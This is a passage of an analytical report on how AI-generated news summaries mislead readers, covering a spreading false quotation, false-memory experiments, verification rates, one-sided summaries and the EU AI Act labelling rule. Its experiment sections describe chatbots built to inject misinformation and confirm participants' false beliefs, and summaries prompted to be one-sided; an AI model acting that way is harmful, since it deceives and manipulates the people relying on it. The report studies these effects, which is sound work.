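The first of these is usually harmless, and the researchers' error count would be less alarming without it. But attribution drift is serious in political reporting. Suppose the leader of the opposition tells a hearing that the minister will raise fuel tax, and a reporter's tool summarises this as "The minister will raise fuel tax." A rival's accusation now appears in the reporter's notes as fact. The Times's tool made the opposite error by attributing words to a speaker who hadn't said them.

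The paper overstates its case when it concludes that models "don't invent facts", because it also reports that several of the hallucinations contained fabricated quotations, and a fabricated quotation is an invented fact about what someone said. It doesn't count the errors of each kind, and only one person did the coding, so "rarely" and "more often" are that person's impressions.

Journalists can still use the researchers' advice to ask who made each claim and whether the document argues the point or only mentions the topic. The researchers also recommend tools that link every claim to a passage, but a link isn't always enough, since the tool in the Times case provided one. A link to a paragraph would have helped more than a link to a video, because a busy reporter is more likely to follow a link if the check takes ten seconds.

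### How a false quotation spreads

Once a news outlet has published a false quotation, other people and other software may repeat it. What's New in Publishing's *The Risk of AI* describes how this happened to Nina Jankowicz, an American researcher who studies disinformation. The Economic Times, an Indian newspaper, published an AI-assisted article about a fake video that appeared to show the arrests of Donald Trump and Barack Obama. The article, which was meant to explain a piece of misinformation, contained a made-up quotation from Jankowicz. It then spread in stages:

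1. Search engines added the article to their indexes.
2. Aggregators, which are sites that republish other outlets' articles, copied it.
3. Systems that supply AI tools with web pages stored it.
4. Versions of the quotation appeared in the answers of language models.

By the last stage, a chatbot can give a false answer by reporting the article faithfully, just as it can with a page of propaganda. Checking the answer against the article would not reveal the error.

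Copies of the quotation look like confirmation. A reader who finds it on four websites may conclude that four outlets checked it, when all four took it from the same article. Software that counts agreement between sources can make the same mistake. Correcting the original doesn't change the copies, and a model that learned the quotation in training will keep it until its developer retrains it or the model retrieves a correction.

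Journalists can be misled in the same way. Les Perreaux, the editor of the Canadian magazine Policy Options, published an article by a writer who was apparently not a real person, partly because other Canadian outlets had already published him. Perreaux told Tobitt and others that this was a "trust cascade" in which "publication itself becomes a credential". Publication in a respected newspaper gives a quotation a similar credential. Most reporters would feel safe repeating it if they attributed it to the newspaper, and few would check it against the speech.

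The evidence about Jankowicz is thin, however. What's New in Publishing tells the story second-hand and doesn't say which models repeated the quotation or how often. It is also unreliable on a related point, attributing the false Ars Technica quotations to a tool based on Claude Code. According to Edwards, that tool refused the job and the paraphrase came after he turned to ChatGPT. The route the article describes is plausible because search-based AI tools do work this way, but one example can't show how often they repeat a printed error.

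The Poilievre quotation seems to have had fewer chances to spread. The version of the article that the San Juan Daily Star in Puerto Rico republished on April 16, Stevis-Gridneff (2026), *Carney seals a majority and remakes Canada's Liberal Party*, mentions complaints that the defections betrayed voters but doesn't quote Poilievre at all. And because the mistake itself made the news, anyone who now searches for the false words should find articles explaining that an AI tool wrote them. A less prominent person misquoted in a less prominent newspaper would probably not get that kind of correction.

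## Two experiments on false memories

People who heard Poilievre speak in April could check the false quotation against their own memory, but wrong information encountered later can distort memory. Two recent experiments tested whether machine summaries can cause this distortion, known as the misinformation effect.

The formula leaves out everyone who watched the press conference or read the article. If summaries can change memories, some of those people should be counted too.

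### A stop sign or a yield sign

The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus began studying the effect in the 1970s. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes her 1974 experiment with John Palmer, in which people watched films of car accidents and estimated the cars' speed. People gave higher estimates when asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other than when the question used a milder verb such as "hit". A week later, those who had heard "smashed" were also more likely to remember broken glass, although the film had shown none.

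In 1978 Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns published experiments in which people saw slides of a red car hitting a pedestrian at a junction. Some people saw a stop sign at the junction and others saw a yield ("give way") sign. In the best-known version, the researchers then asked whether another car had passed the red one while it was stopped at the stop sign. The sign was wrong for people who had seen a yield sign, but they had little reason to think about it because the question was about the other car. Finally, everyone looked at two slides, one with each sign, and chose the one they had seen before. When the question had mentioned the right sign, 75% of people chose correctly, compared with 41% when it had mentioned the wrong one.

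The whole series included five experiments and a pilot, with 1,242 participants. Misleading information had a larger effect when it came just before the memory test than when it came straight after the slides. By then people's memory of the sign had presumably faded, while the false detail was fresh. If the same is true of news, a faulty recap of a debate may mislead viewers more if they read it several days later than if they read it the same evening.

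Psychologists disagree about what happens in memory, and several explanations would produce the same wrong answer. The false detail may overwrite the true one, or the two may blend. Both may also survive, with the false one easier to retrieve because it is more recent. Or many people may never have noticed the sign, or soon forgotten it, and relied on the researchers' question to fill the gap.

### The MIT experiment

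Loftus also worked on the first of the two recent experiments, which used written articles. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, gave 180 people an article to read. The articles covered three subjects: a shoplifting case in Britain, the effect of funding on drug development, and Thai politics after the 2023 election. Each participant then did one of five things:

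1. nothing further
2. read an honest summary of the article
3. read a misleading summary of it
4. discussed it with an honest chatbot
5. discussed it with a misleading chatbot

*Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a memory test with 15 questions, ten about true points and five about false ones. Participants could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". If the article had been about the fuel tax, for example, a question about a false point might have been whether the minister wanted the money for road repairs, and someone who answered "yes" would have a false memory of the article.

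The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot increased them significantly more. People who talked with the misleading chatbot were about 2.9 times as likely to form false memories as those who did nothing further. They also remembered less of the true information.

The summary result matters most for news, because the people who read the misleading summary had read the correct article first, but it is also the less certain result. The abstract uses the word "significantly" only for the chatbot, and the groups were small. If the groups were equal in size, each had 36 people and gave 180 answers to the false questions, five per person. Suppose 20% of those answers were false memories. The 95% margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 8 percentage points if the answers were independent, and about 18 if each person's five answers were always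 the same. An experiment of this size can detect a large effect but can't measure a modest one accurately.

The ratio of 2.9 can't go into the formula either. It could mean a rise from 5% to 15% of answers or from 20% to 58%, and the number of misled readers would be very different in each case.

An earlier experiment by many of the same researchers suggests why the chatbot did more harm than the summary. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a video of an armed robbery, then had some of them answer a chatbot's questions about it. The robbers had arrived on foot, but the chatbot confirmed one participant's mistaken belief that they had come by car, repeated it, and explained why the car was important. Chan and colleagues think this kind of feedback strengthens a false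 memory. A summary can introduce a false detail but can't then confirm a reader's belief in it.

This is a reason to worry more about AI assistants than about phone alerts, since many people who use chatbots for news ask them follow-up questions. But a conversation takes longer than a summary and may mention the false detail more often. To test whether the conversation itself causes more false memories, researchers would need to compare it with a summary that repeats the false detail just as often.

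A false memory in the MIT experiment may also be a mistake about where a detail came from. Someone who reads an article and then its summary may correctly remember reading about road repairs but forget which text mentioned them. Even this mistake harms a news outlet, because the reader believes that the outlet reported something it did not. Pataranutaporn pointed out that nobody needs to build a fake New York Times website if they can convince readers that they once saw something in the Times. "People don't usually question their own memory," he said in an article published by the Deccan Herald.

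He was talking about deliberate manipulation, and the experiment also involved malicious chatbots. Readers can't see intent in a text, so a false detail should have the same effect whether someone planted it or a model produced it by accident. But someone trying to deceive will choose believable details, while a faulty summariser sometimes produces absurd ones.

### Twenty summaries of a car crash

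The second experiment updated the one from 1978. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) first checked what kinds of errors models make when they summarise a video. They used two 25-second animated clips from earlier memory research. In both, a red car approaches a junction, turns right and hits a pedestrian, who falls, gets up and meets the driver. The only important difference is that one clip has a stop sign and the other a yield sign.

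ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarised both clips five times, for a total of 20 summaries. The prompt asked for a factual, neutral summary of at least 300 words, without speculation or invented facts. The researchers had listed 19 central details in advance and compared each summary with the list.

| Result | Summaries |
|---|---|
| At least one error of any kind | 20 of 20 |
| No mention of the collision | 19 of 20 |
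| A less important detail was wrong | 18 of 20 |
| A central detail was wrong | 13 of 20 |
| Added something that was not in the clip | 12 of 20 |

Each summary had between 7 and 21 errors. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the 19 central details, or about ten. They also added details, including extra pedestrians, extra vehicles and erratic driving. One summary stated that the pedestrian had not entered the road.

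These results are much worse than those for written news, and poor summarising can't fully explain them. When Vectara introduced its harder test of text summaries, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate of the models compared. The cause is probably how the models process video. They often receive it as a series of still pictures, and a collision that lasts a fraction of a second may fall between two of them or look like a car standing near a person. This is a guess, but it would explain how a model could describe the junction at length and miss the crash.

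The prompt may have made the additions more likely, because it required at least 300 words about 25 seconds in which one thing happens. A model that runs out of events to describe still has to reach the minimum. But the prompt doesn't explain the omissions, since 300 words left plenty of room to mention the collision.

Eiger said she was "struck by how bad the summaries were", according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026). They were bad, but 20 summaries of two nearly identical cartoons can't provide an error rate for video in general. They are even weaker evidence about videos of press conferences, where most of the information is in the words and a model can work from a transcript.

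### Reading about the wrong sign

For the second part, the researchers recruited American adults through Prolific, a website that finds people for online studies. Of the 360 who began, 331 finished, and 328 remained after the researchers removed those who failed attention checks. The Russian-language *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* (Khusainov, 2026) gives the fullest account of the results.

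The experiment had four steps:

1. Each participant watched one of the two clips.
2. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary of it. Some summaries named the sign from the clip and others named the wrong one.
3. The researchers told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a professional transcriber had. In fact all the summaries were edited versions of text from ChatGPT.
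4. Participants answered 12 questions about the original video, each with two possible answers. The key question was whether the car had approached a stop sign or a yield sign.

Of those who had read a consistent summary, 83.6% answered the key question correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who had read a misleading one. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 95% margin of error on this 38.8-point difference is roughly 10 points either way, so chance can't plausibly explain it. The difference is close to the 34 points in the 1978 experiment, where the false detail came from a question instead of a written summary.

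SmarterArticles describes 44.8% as worse than a coin toss, but with about 164 people in the group, a true rate of 50% could easily have produced that figure.

The participants remembered most of the video correctly. They answered the 11 other questions correctly 91.4% of the time on average, and 96.6% remembered that the scene took place in daylight, which the summary had not mentioned. A false detail seems to change people's answers about that detail without affecting the rest of their memory. This makes the error hard for them to notice, because people who remember nearly everything correctly have good reason to trust their memory.

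Knowing that an AI had written the summary made little difference. Among people who read the misleading version, 46.3% of those who believed an AI wrote it answered correctly, compared with 43.4% of those who believed a person did. Neuroscience News concludes that the knowledge offered "zero cognitive defense", which is too strong. With about 82 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 15 points, so the AI label could have improved accuracy by as much as 18 points or reduced it by as much as 12. The experiment rules out a label that protects nearly everyone, but not one that helps a little. Sim and colleagues also found no significant link between the effect and either trust in AI or frequency of chatbot use, but, as Khusainov notes, that doesn't prove there is none.

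### Did the summary change anyone's memory?

The large gap shows that the summaries changed people's answers. It doesn't show that they changed people's memories, because the results also fit an account in which no memory changed at all. Suppose the participants fell into three groups:

| Group | Share (%) | Correct after consistent summary (%) | Correct after misleading summary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
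| Remembers the sign and ignores the summary | 28.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Has forgotten the sign and follows the summary | 38.8 | 100 | 0 |
| Has forgotten the sign and guesses | 32.8 | 50 | 50 |
| All participants | 100 | 83.6 | 44.8 |

The totals in the last row match the experiment's results exactly. In this account, the misleading summary fooled only people who already had no memory of the sign.

The account is probably too simple. It requires that only 28.4% of people remembered the sign, although they did very well on the other questions. The sign may have been much less memorable than the rest of the scene, but the gap seems too wide for that alone to explain it. The numbers fit equally well with the opposite extreme, in which everyone in the middle group remembered the sign until the summary changed their minds.

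A group who watched the clip but read no summary could have helped to distinguish the two accounts. About 64% of that group would have answered correctly if everyone in the middle group had already forgotten the sign and had to guess, and about 84% if everyone in the middle group had remembered it. The MIT experiment has the advantage of including people who had no further task after reading the article.

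Leaving the false answer out of the test would also help. People who had seen a stop sign and read about a yield sign could choose between a stop sign and, say, a traffic light. They would do worse than people who had read nothing false if the summary had erased the stop sign from their memory, but just as well if the memory had survived, because they could not pick the yield sign.

The distinction matters less for judging the harm that news summaries do than it does to psychologists. A viewer who has forgotten what the minister said about the March budget and accepts a summary's claim that she announced a January rise is just as wrong as one whose memory has changed. Either way, the difference of 38.8 points is a fair estimate of the share of people whose answer depended on the summary.

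### What follows for news

The crash experiment makes it possible to add the missing group to the formula. Suppose 100,000 people watch the minister's press conference and read a machine summary of it the next day, and that one summary in 20 has a serious error, as in the earlier example. If the errors work like the wrong road sign, then

100,000 × 0.05 × 0.388 = 1,940

people come away with a false account of something they saw for themselves. The 0.388 replaces the last two factors of the formula, because it already combines missing the error with accepting it. It is almost the same as the 40% that the earlier example assumed for those two factors together (0.8 × 0.5), but this is a coincidence, since the earlier numbers were invented and described people who had not seen the source.

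Most people who read a summary of a press conference have not watched it, and an error is likely to affect them more. The participants in both experiments had memories that could contradict the false detail. People who know only the summary have nothing to compare it with, so if they believe and remember the error, it becomes all they know about that detail. Strictly speaking, this is ordinary learning from an incorrect text rather than the misinformation effect, which requires an earlier memory to distort.

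Machine summaries may even be unusually good for this kind of learning. In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) found that people who read AI-generated summaries of historical events recalled more facts than people who read texts written by humans. Whatever makes true statements in such summaries easy to remember, perhaps the plain and orderly writing, would presumably help readers remember false ones just as much.

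Planting errors, by contrast, can make summaries seem more misleading than they are in ordinary use. The 38.8 points apply only to people who received a summary with the wrong sign in it, and the researchers gave one to everyone in the misleading groups. In ordinary use, most people who read a summary get one without a serious error. The experiments therefore show what may happen to people who read a similar error, but not how many people summaries mislead.

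How much an error distorts memory depends heavily on the kind of error. A road sign is a small, plausible detail that few people have strong opinions about. Some real errors are similar, such as crediting Zelensky with his economy minister's words, but others are not, such as an Apple summary's false claim that Trump had endorsed Walz. Researchers who choose a detail that people easily misremember will measure a larger effect than the average real error would produce.

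The experiment also didn't test omissions, the most common fault in the 20 video summaries. Someone who saw a car hit a pedestrian probably wouldn't forget the collision because a summary left it out. Omissions are more dangerous to people who never saw the event. A reader who relied only on one of those 19 summaries wouldn't know that the crash had happened.

The timing of the tests could have made the effect look larger or smaller than it would be in daily life. Participants in the crash experiment answered the questions soon after reading the summary, and the false detail might fade within weeks. But when Chan and colleagues tested their participants again a week later, the number of false memories that the chatbot had produced had not fallen, and people were still more confident in them than the comparison group were in theirs. A longer wait before reading the summary would probably increase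 the effect, as it did in 1978. The participants read theirs after a day or two, whereas a voter might read a chatbot's account of a debate weeks later, just before an election.

Participants also read the summary because the task required it. Someone glancing at a lock screen may take in less and so be misled less. But participants met the false detail in only one text, while a false claim in the news may appear in a phone alert, a search result and a friend's message on the same day. Earlier research that Chan and colleagues cite found that repeated suggestions made people more likely to remember things they had not witnessed. Repetition could also help people get the facts right, since those who follow a major story usually see several reports of it, but the participants had no second account of the crash.

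Political loyalty could strengthen or weaken the effect. People have no reason to favour one account of a stop sign, but many who watch a debate want one side to win. They may readily accept a false detail that makes an opponent look bad and reject one that embarrasses their own candidate. The average effect might then be similar to the one in the experiment, but the people misled would be those most inclined to repeat the error. Neither experiment measured whether a false detail changed anyone's opinion or behaviour, though summaries can affect decisions. In research on product reviews, 84% of people said they would buy a product after reading AI summaries, compared with 52% after reading the original reviews, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*.

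Using video limits the crash experiment less than it may seem, because people also watch debates and press conferences and then read about them. Viewers of a debate, however, have to remember what people said, often in long and careful sentences. Most people forget exact wording quickly, so they might accept a summary that turned "I'm not ruling anything out" into "I'm considering it" even more readily than participants accepted the wrong sign. The MIT experiment, which used written articles, suggests that the effect is not limited to pictures.

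Sim and colleagues draw a conclusion about "humans-in-the-loop", the people an organisation relies on to catch a machine's mistakes. They were thinking mainly of police officers who check machine-written reports of incidents they attended. A reporter who sat through a council meeting and then approves a machine summary of it is in the same position. She may feel qualified to approve it from memory because she was there, but once she has read the summary, her memory is no longer independent of it. She could protect herself by writing down the main points before opening the summary, and by checking names, numbers and quotations against the recording.

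## Whether readers notice, check or discount a summary

The worked example of the formula assumed that 80% of people miss a serious error in a summary and that half of those people believe the error. Researchers have measured related quantities, though mostly with medical notes, product reviews and health searches rather than news. In their tests, people usually missed an error unless something led them to the relevant passage of the source, and summaries swayed even people who had a low opinion of them.

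### Finding an error with the source alongside

Errors should be easiest to notice when the summary and its source are on the same screen. Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) used this arrangement in a test with medical notes, described in *Traceable Text*. In one version, pointing at a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage of the note. The other version had no links, so readers had to search for the passage.

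One summary reported that a doctor had asked for tests to monitor a patient's blood pressure. The note recorded only that her high blood pressure was stable and that she should continue as before. A patient who doesn't know medical shorthand could easily miss the contradiction, but a link lets her compare the two statements. A phrase with no matching passage is not highlighted, which should also make a reader suspicious.

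The researchers recruited 21 people, of whom 20 finished. Each person answered four questions about summaries containing real errors that GPT-4 had made, two with links and two without. To answer correctly, they had to notice that the summary and the note disagreed. They then answered four similar questions about summaries that doctors had checked. Every question had five options, and people had to tick all the right ones, so guessing would succeed only about 3% of the time.

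| | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers when the summary had an error (%) | 12.5 | 70 |
| Right answers when doctors had checked the summary (%) | 75 | 90 |
| Average time per question when the summary had an error (minutes) | 2.9 | 1.8 |

The 12.5% is 5 right answers out of 40. People reported about the same confidence in their answers with and without links, so most of those who missed an error probably did not realize it.

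Some people answered wrongly even when the summary was sound, so these percentages are not quite the share who noticed an error. Dividing the first row by the second gives a rough correction. Without links, 12.5 / 75 = 0.17, so about 17% noticed the error and 83% missed it. With links, 70 / 90 = 0.78, so about 22% missed it. This assumes that the two sets of questions were equally hard and that nobody found the right answer without noticing the error. The 83% is close to the 80% in the worked example, but with so few people the true figure could be much higher or lower.

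News readers might do better than this, because a news article is easier to read than a medical note and they may already know the story. But they usually have less help. Someone who reads a phone alert lacks both things the people in the test had, which were the source in front of them and a question that pointed them towards the error.

The links, which GPT-4 created, were also imperfect. Doctors reviewed 159 of them and judged 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a wrong link could make a false claim look well supported. Even so, linking a phrase to a passage is far more useful than linking to a whole article, as AI assistants did in the broadcasters' test.

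### How many people open the source

Two figures from the Digital News Report 2026 seem to contradict each other. According to one, 42% of people always or often click through from a chatbot's answer to the original source, and according to the other, only 4% do. The two figures count different groups. Press Gazette gives the 42% as a share of people who use chatbots for news. In an episode of the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), Amy Ross Arguedas, who co-wrote the report, gives the 4% as a share of all respondents in 27 markets, most of whom don't use chatbots for news at all. Since about 10% of people use them weekly, the two figures fit together:

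0.10 × 0.42 = 0.042, or about 4%

The match is only approximate, because the 10% comes from all 48 markets in the survey. PPC Land, a marketing news site, mistakenly reported the 4% as a share of chatbot users. That would mean 96% of them rarely or only sometimes open a source, but the correct figure is 58%.

The same confusion affects comparisons between chatbots and other ways of finding news. Across all respondents, 19% say they always or often click through from search engines and 17% from social media, compared with 4% from chatbots. The gap is largely because far more people use search and social media, so it doesn't show that a person is four or five times as likely to open a source from a search page as from a chatbot.

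The 42% figure for chatbot users varies widely by country, from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. It is also probably too high. Arguedas pointed out that people may misremember what they did or give the answer that makes them look good. People think they ought to open the source of a news story.

The Decoder reports that only 44% of chatbot users who click through do so to verify facts, and 43% to check the source. If the 44% applies to those who click always or often, about 18% of chatbot news users (0.42 × 0.44) regularly open a source to verify something. Some of the others will still notice an error when they read the article for more detail and find that it doesn't match the summary. But the medical test suggests that many people can miss the difference even when they look at a summary and its source together.

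The survey question covered only standalone chatbots. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites Pew research that found Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears. Google has argued in a legal dispute that people can verify the sources of its AI Overviews. They can, but the summary makes them less likely to check even though it gives them more need to.

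### Trust in summaries and blame for their errors

People who don't check a summary may still decide not to believe it. Surveys differ too widely to show how many do. In a 2025 BBC survey, more than a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI summaries. In the Digital News Report 2026, just 6% of people in the UK said they trusted answers from AI chatbots, compared with a fifth across all markets.

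The gap probably reflects what people imagined when they answered, since opinion couldn't plausibly have changed that much in a few months. "AI summaries" suggests a tool that does the simple-sounding job of shortening a text it has been given, while "answers from AI chatbots" suggests one that has to supply the facts itself. If so, people may trust a chatbot's summary of a BBC article more than its answer to a question about the same event, even if both come from the same page.

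The formula's result depends heavily on which survey is used. Of the 40,000 people who missed the error in the worked example, 2,400 would be misled if 6% believed it, and 14,000 if 35% did. Neither figure is a good estimate, because a person's general opinion of AI is a poor guide to whether they will believe a particular sentence. Someone who says she distrusts chatbots may still believe that a minister ruled out a tax rise, because the claim seems ordinary.

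Reuters Institute data also show a link between trust and use across countries, with more chatbot use where trust in chatbots is higher. People who trust chatbots are presumably more likely to start using them, and users who don't notice errors have little reason to stop trusting them. Since most errors are hard to notice, people could keep trusting an unreliable chatbot.

Some readers who notice an error blame the news outlet. In the BBC survey, 42% said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its work contained an error (this is separate from the 42% who click through). That reaction is unfair if the article was right, but understandable, because readers see the outlet's name beside the false claim and may not know who wrote the summary. Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, and they may be more or less forgiving when they find a real error.

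An error can therefore harm an outlet whether or not readers notice it, since those who miss it may attribute the false claim to the outlet and those who notice it may trust the outlet less. In the worked example, 50,000 people received a faulty summary and 20% of them, or 10,000, noticed the error. If 42% of those 10,000 lost some trust in the outlet, that would add 4,200 people to the 20,000 who were misled.

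Helping readers notice errors would leave fewer of them misled but could lead more of them to blame the outlet. If links reduced the share who missed the error to 22%, as in the medical test, only 5,500 people would be misled, but 39,000 would notice the error and about 16,400 of those might blame the outlet. The actual number who blame it should be lower, because readers who find an error by following a link can see that the outlet got it right. A warning that a summary "may contain errors" makes readers doubt the claim without showing them what the outlet reported.

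### One-sided summaries of search results

Noticing errors does not protect readers from a summary that is accurate but leaves out one side of an argument. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025; not the team that audited AI Overviews) tested the effect of such summaries on 2,004 American adults.

Each person saw a mock page of search results about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. The page listed 12 results in random order: four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. For most people, it also had a summary of about 100 words above the results. GPT-4o wrote the summary, with instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. All the information in the summary was also in the results. A control group saw the same results with no summary.

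The table shows how far each summary moved people from the control group's average, on scales from 1 to 6. Positive numbers mean a more favourable view.

| | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | +0.38 | −0.40 |
| Intention to consume | +0.15 (could be chance) | −0.35 |
| View on policy | +0.06 (could be chance) | −0.34 |

The effects on attitude are small, about a quarter of a standard deviation each. But they go in opposite directions, so people who saw different summaries of the same 12 results ended up about 0.8 points apart. Summaries of harms seem to have had a wider effect than summaries of benefits, although the difference was not statistically significant.

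Whether a summary appeared had more effect than where it appeared on the page. Summaries at the top changed readers' attitudes more than those in the middle, mainly when they were about harms, but position made no clear difference to intentions or policy views. Moving AI Overviews further down the page would therefore remove only part of their influence.

The experiment is an unusually clean test of omission, because the full range of results was on the same page and people's opinions still moved towards the summary. However, people couldn't click on the results. The researchers also measured opinions within minutes, so the effect may fade. They had told GPT-4o to be one-sided, so the experiment can't show how often summaries are one-sided in ordinary use.

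Summaries of benefits had more effect on people who knew less about the topic. If the same is true of news, a one-sided summary will influence readers most when a story is new and nobody knows much about it.

### Swayed by a source they ranked lower

People may discount a summary less than they think they do. Wang and colleagues gave 278 people in the United States information about four products, a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. The experiment had three stages:

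1. Participants read the product description and rated the product from 1 to 5.
2. They read either an AI summary of customer reviews or four of the reviews, and rated it again.
3. They read whichever of the two they had not yet seen, and rated it a third time.

The researchers took summaries from Amazon and rewrote each by hand into a positive and a negative version about the same features. The reviews could also be positive or negative, so they sometimes contradicted the summary. At the end, participants ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by helpfulness.

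On average, a summary moved readers' attitudes 0.64 points in its own direction. According to the researchers' equations, the shift was about 0.89 points when the summary came before the reviews and 0.39 when it came after. The reviews had about the same effect in either position, and when the summary and reviews disagreed, people sided more with the reviews.

Participants ranked the summary above the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, but it had the larger influence on their ratings in about 28%. Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much summaries affect them. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and participants who ranked the summary below the reviews could still have found it helpful.

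How they measured influence may explain part of the gap. Suppose a negative summary lowers someone's rating of the camera from 4 to 2, and four negative reviews then leave it at 2. By this measure the summary had all the influence, but the reviews might have lowered the rating just as far if they had come first. A person who ranks the reviews higher may only mean that the reviews gave better reasons. A better test would compare the rankings with the ratings of people who saw only the summary or only the reviews.

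The evidence for the order effect is stronger because the researchers assigned the order at random. The effect suggests that people who read a false summary and then open the article will mostly correct their view. But AI Overviews and phone alerts appear before the source, when summaries have the most influence.

In the shopping experiment, a summary had less effect when people read it after the reviews, but in the car crash experiment, a summary changed many people's answers about a video they had already seen. The delay probably explains the difference, since participants in the shopping experiment had read the reviews moments earlier, while those in the crash experiment had seen the video at least a day before.

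### Changes of tone

A summary can also sway people by changing the tone of its source. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had language models summarise product reviews and media interviews, then used another model to label each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from its source's in 26.4% of cases.

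An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), has separate figures for 1,000 interviews from NPR and CNN. The label changed in 22% to 26% of them, depending on the model. The most common changes were from negative to neutral (9% to 13%) and from neutral to negative (7% to 9%). Reversals between positive and negative made up less than 1%. The summarizing models were small or old. Some of the changes may also be mistakes by the model that assigned the labels, because many interviews must be close to the line between neutral and negative.

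In the purchase experiment mentioned earlier, which was part of the same research, the purchase rate was 83.7% after a positive AI summary and 52.3% after the original review. The abstract describes this as being "32% more likely" to buy, but 32 is roughly the difference in percentage points. The relative increase was 60% (83.7 / 52.3 = 1.60).

This gap can't serve as an estimate for news. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the experiment had only 70 participants, and the researchers chose examples with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive. In the interviews such reversals were the rarest kind of change. The experiment shows that people respond to a summary that turns a bad review into a good one, but not how they respond when a summary makes an angry senator sound calm.

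When summaries of ordinary news change an article's slant, they usually seem to make it more neutral. Xia and colleagues found that browsers' summaries were more neutral than the original for about 31% of politically slanted articles, and remained neutral for about 95% of neutral articles. If summaries influence opinion through their tone, they may moderate it more often than they inflame it.

The moderation was uneven, though. All three browsers toned down articles favourable to Republicans more often than articles critical of them.

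| Article's attitude | More neutral summary when favourable (%) | More neutral summary when critical (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Towards Republicans | 41.2 | 22.6 |
| Towards Democrats | 34.9 | 33.3 |

A person who read only the summaries would miss more of the praise for Republicans than of the criticism. Xia and colleagues suggest that this may reflect how articles express the two attitudes. For example, articles might criticize by reporting events, which a summary has to keep, but praise with a few adjectives. That would make the difference weaker evidence of bias in the models, but readers would get the same uneven summaries either way. The study did not have anyone read the summaries and report an opinion, so their effect on voters is unknown.

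### What people learn from summaries

AI summaries can help readers as well as mislead them. Karell and colleagues ran two experiments on how much people remember from GPT-4o summaries of historical events.

In the first, 193 people read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919. Half read an AI summary of about 500 words, and half read a text adapted from a blog post by experts at the University of Washington. Those who read the AI summary answered more factual questions correctly, but the test favored the AI summary because the researchers had given GPT-4o the questions and answers and told it to include the information.

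The second experiment removed most of that advantage. About 1,900 people read about the strike and about student protests in 1968, in an AI summary or in a Wikipedia article that the researchers had shortened to a similar length. This time the researchers wrote the questions after the texts and chose ones that every version answered. Readers of the AI summaries again scored higher, by 0.48 standard deviations, the same margin as in the first experiment. If scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the AI summary would outscore a randomly chosen reader of the Wikipedia text about 63% of the time.

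The improvement held for men and women and across levels of income, education and digital skill. The AI texts tended to have shorter sentences and score better on standard readability measures, which may be why people remembered more. The researchers tested recall immediately after reading, so the advantage might not last, and two historical events are a narrow basis for conclusions about news.

The texts in these experiments were also accurate, so the benefit they showed applies only to accurate summaries. In the browser audit, a summary had about 33 supported sentences for every contradicted one (82.8 / 2.5), so a person who remembered everything would take in far more accurate reporting than errors. The summary might still not be worth reading, because one false sentence about who won an election matters more than many true ones about the turnout. Its value also depends on what the person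 would otherwise have read. A summary is probably a gain for someone who would have read nothing, but someone who would have read the full article loses detail and risks being misinformed.

Karell and colleagues also tested summaries with a deliberately conservative or liberal slant, and people again remembered more from these than from Wikipedia. But slant can affect opinions even when it doesn't change recall. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, a related paper by Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), examined both slants that researchers requested and slants that models show by default. AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias* quotes Karell saying that a chatbot's account of history can influence opinions "even when the information provided is accurate". He called the effects modest but thought they could add up for people who use chatbots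 often.

These effects fall outside the formula, which covers only people who believe something false. A reader who learns ten true facts from a slanted summary is better informed but may also have moved towards the summary's point of view. Checking the facts against the source would not reveal this influence, because they would all be correct.

### The European Union's labelling rule

One response is to tell readers when a machine wrote what they are reading. Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, requires this for text that AI has generated or altered and that is "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". The deployer, meaning the organisation or professional using the AI system, must disclose clearly that the text is artificial, no later than when readers first see it.

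The rule has an exemption that matters greatly for journalism. A publisher doesn't have to label the text if two conditions hold:

1. The text has gone through human review or editorial control.
2. A person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

Both are necessary, so a newspaper that takes responsibility for an automatic feed nobody reads would still need a label. The table applies the rule to several of the cases above, as if they had all happened in the EU after August 2026. Courts have yet to settle many of these questions, so the answers are only an interpretation of the text.

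| Case | Would Article 50(4) require a label? |
|---|---|
| Politico's live summaries without human editing | Probably yes |
| Bullet points that an editor checks before a news site prints them | No |
| The false Poilievre quotation in the New York Times | Probably not, if editors reviewed the article |
| Apple's summaries of news alerts | Unclear, because a phone writes each one for a single person and may not be publishing it |
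| A chatbot's answer about the news | Unclear for the same reason, though another part of Article 50 requires that people know they are dealing with AI |

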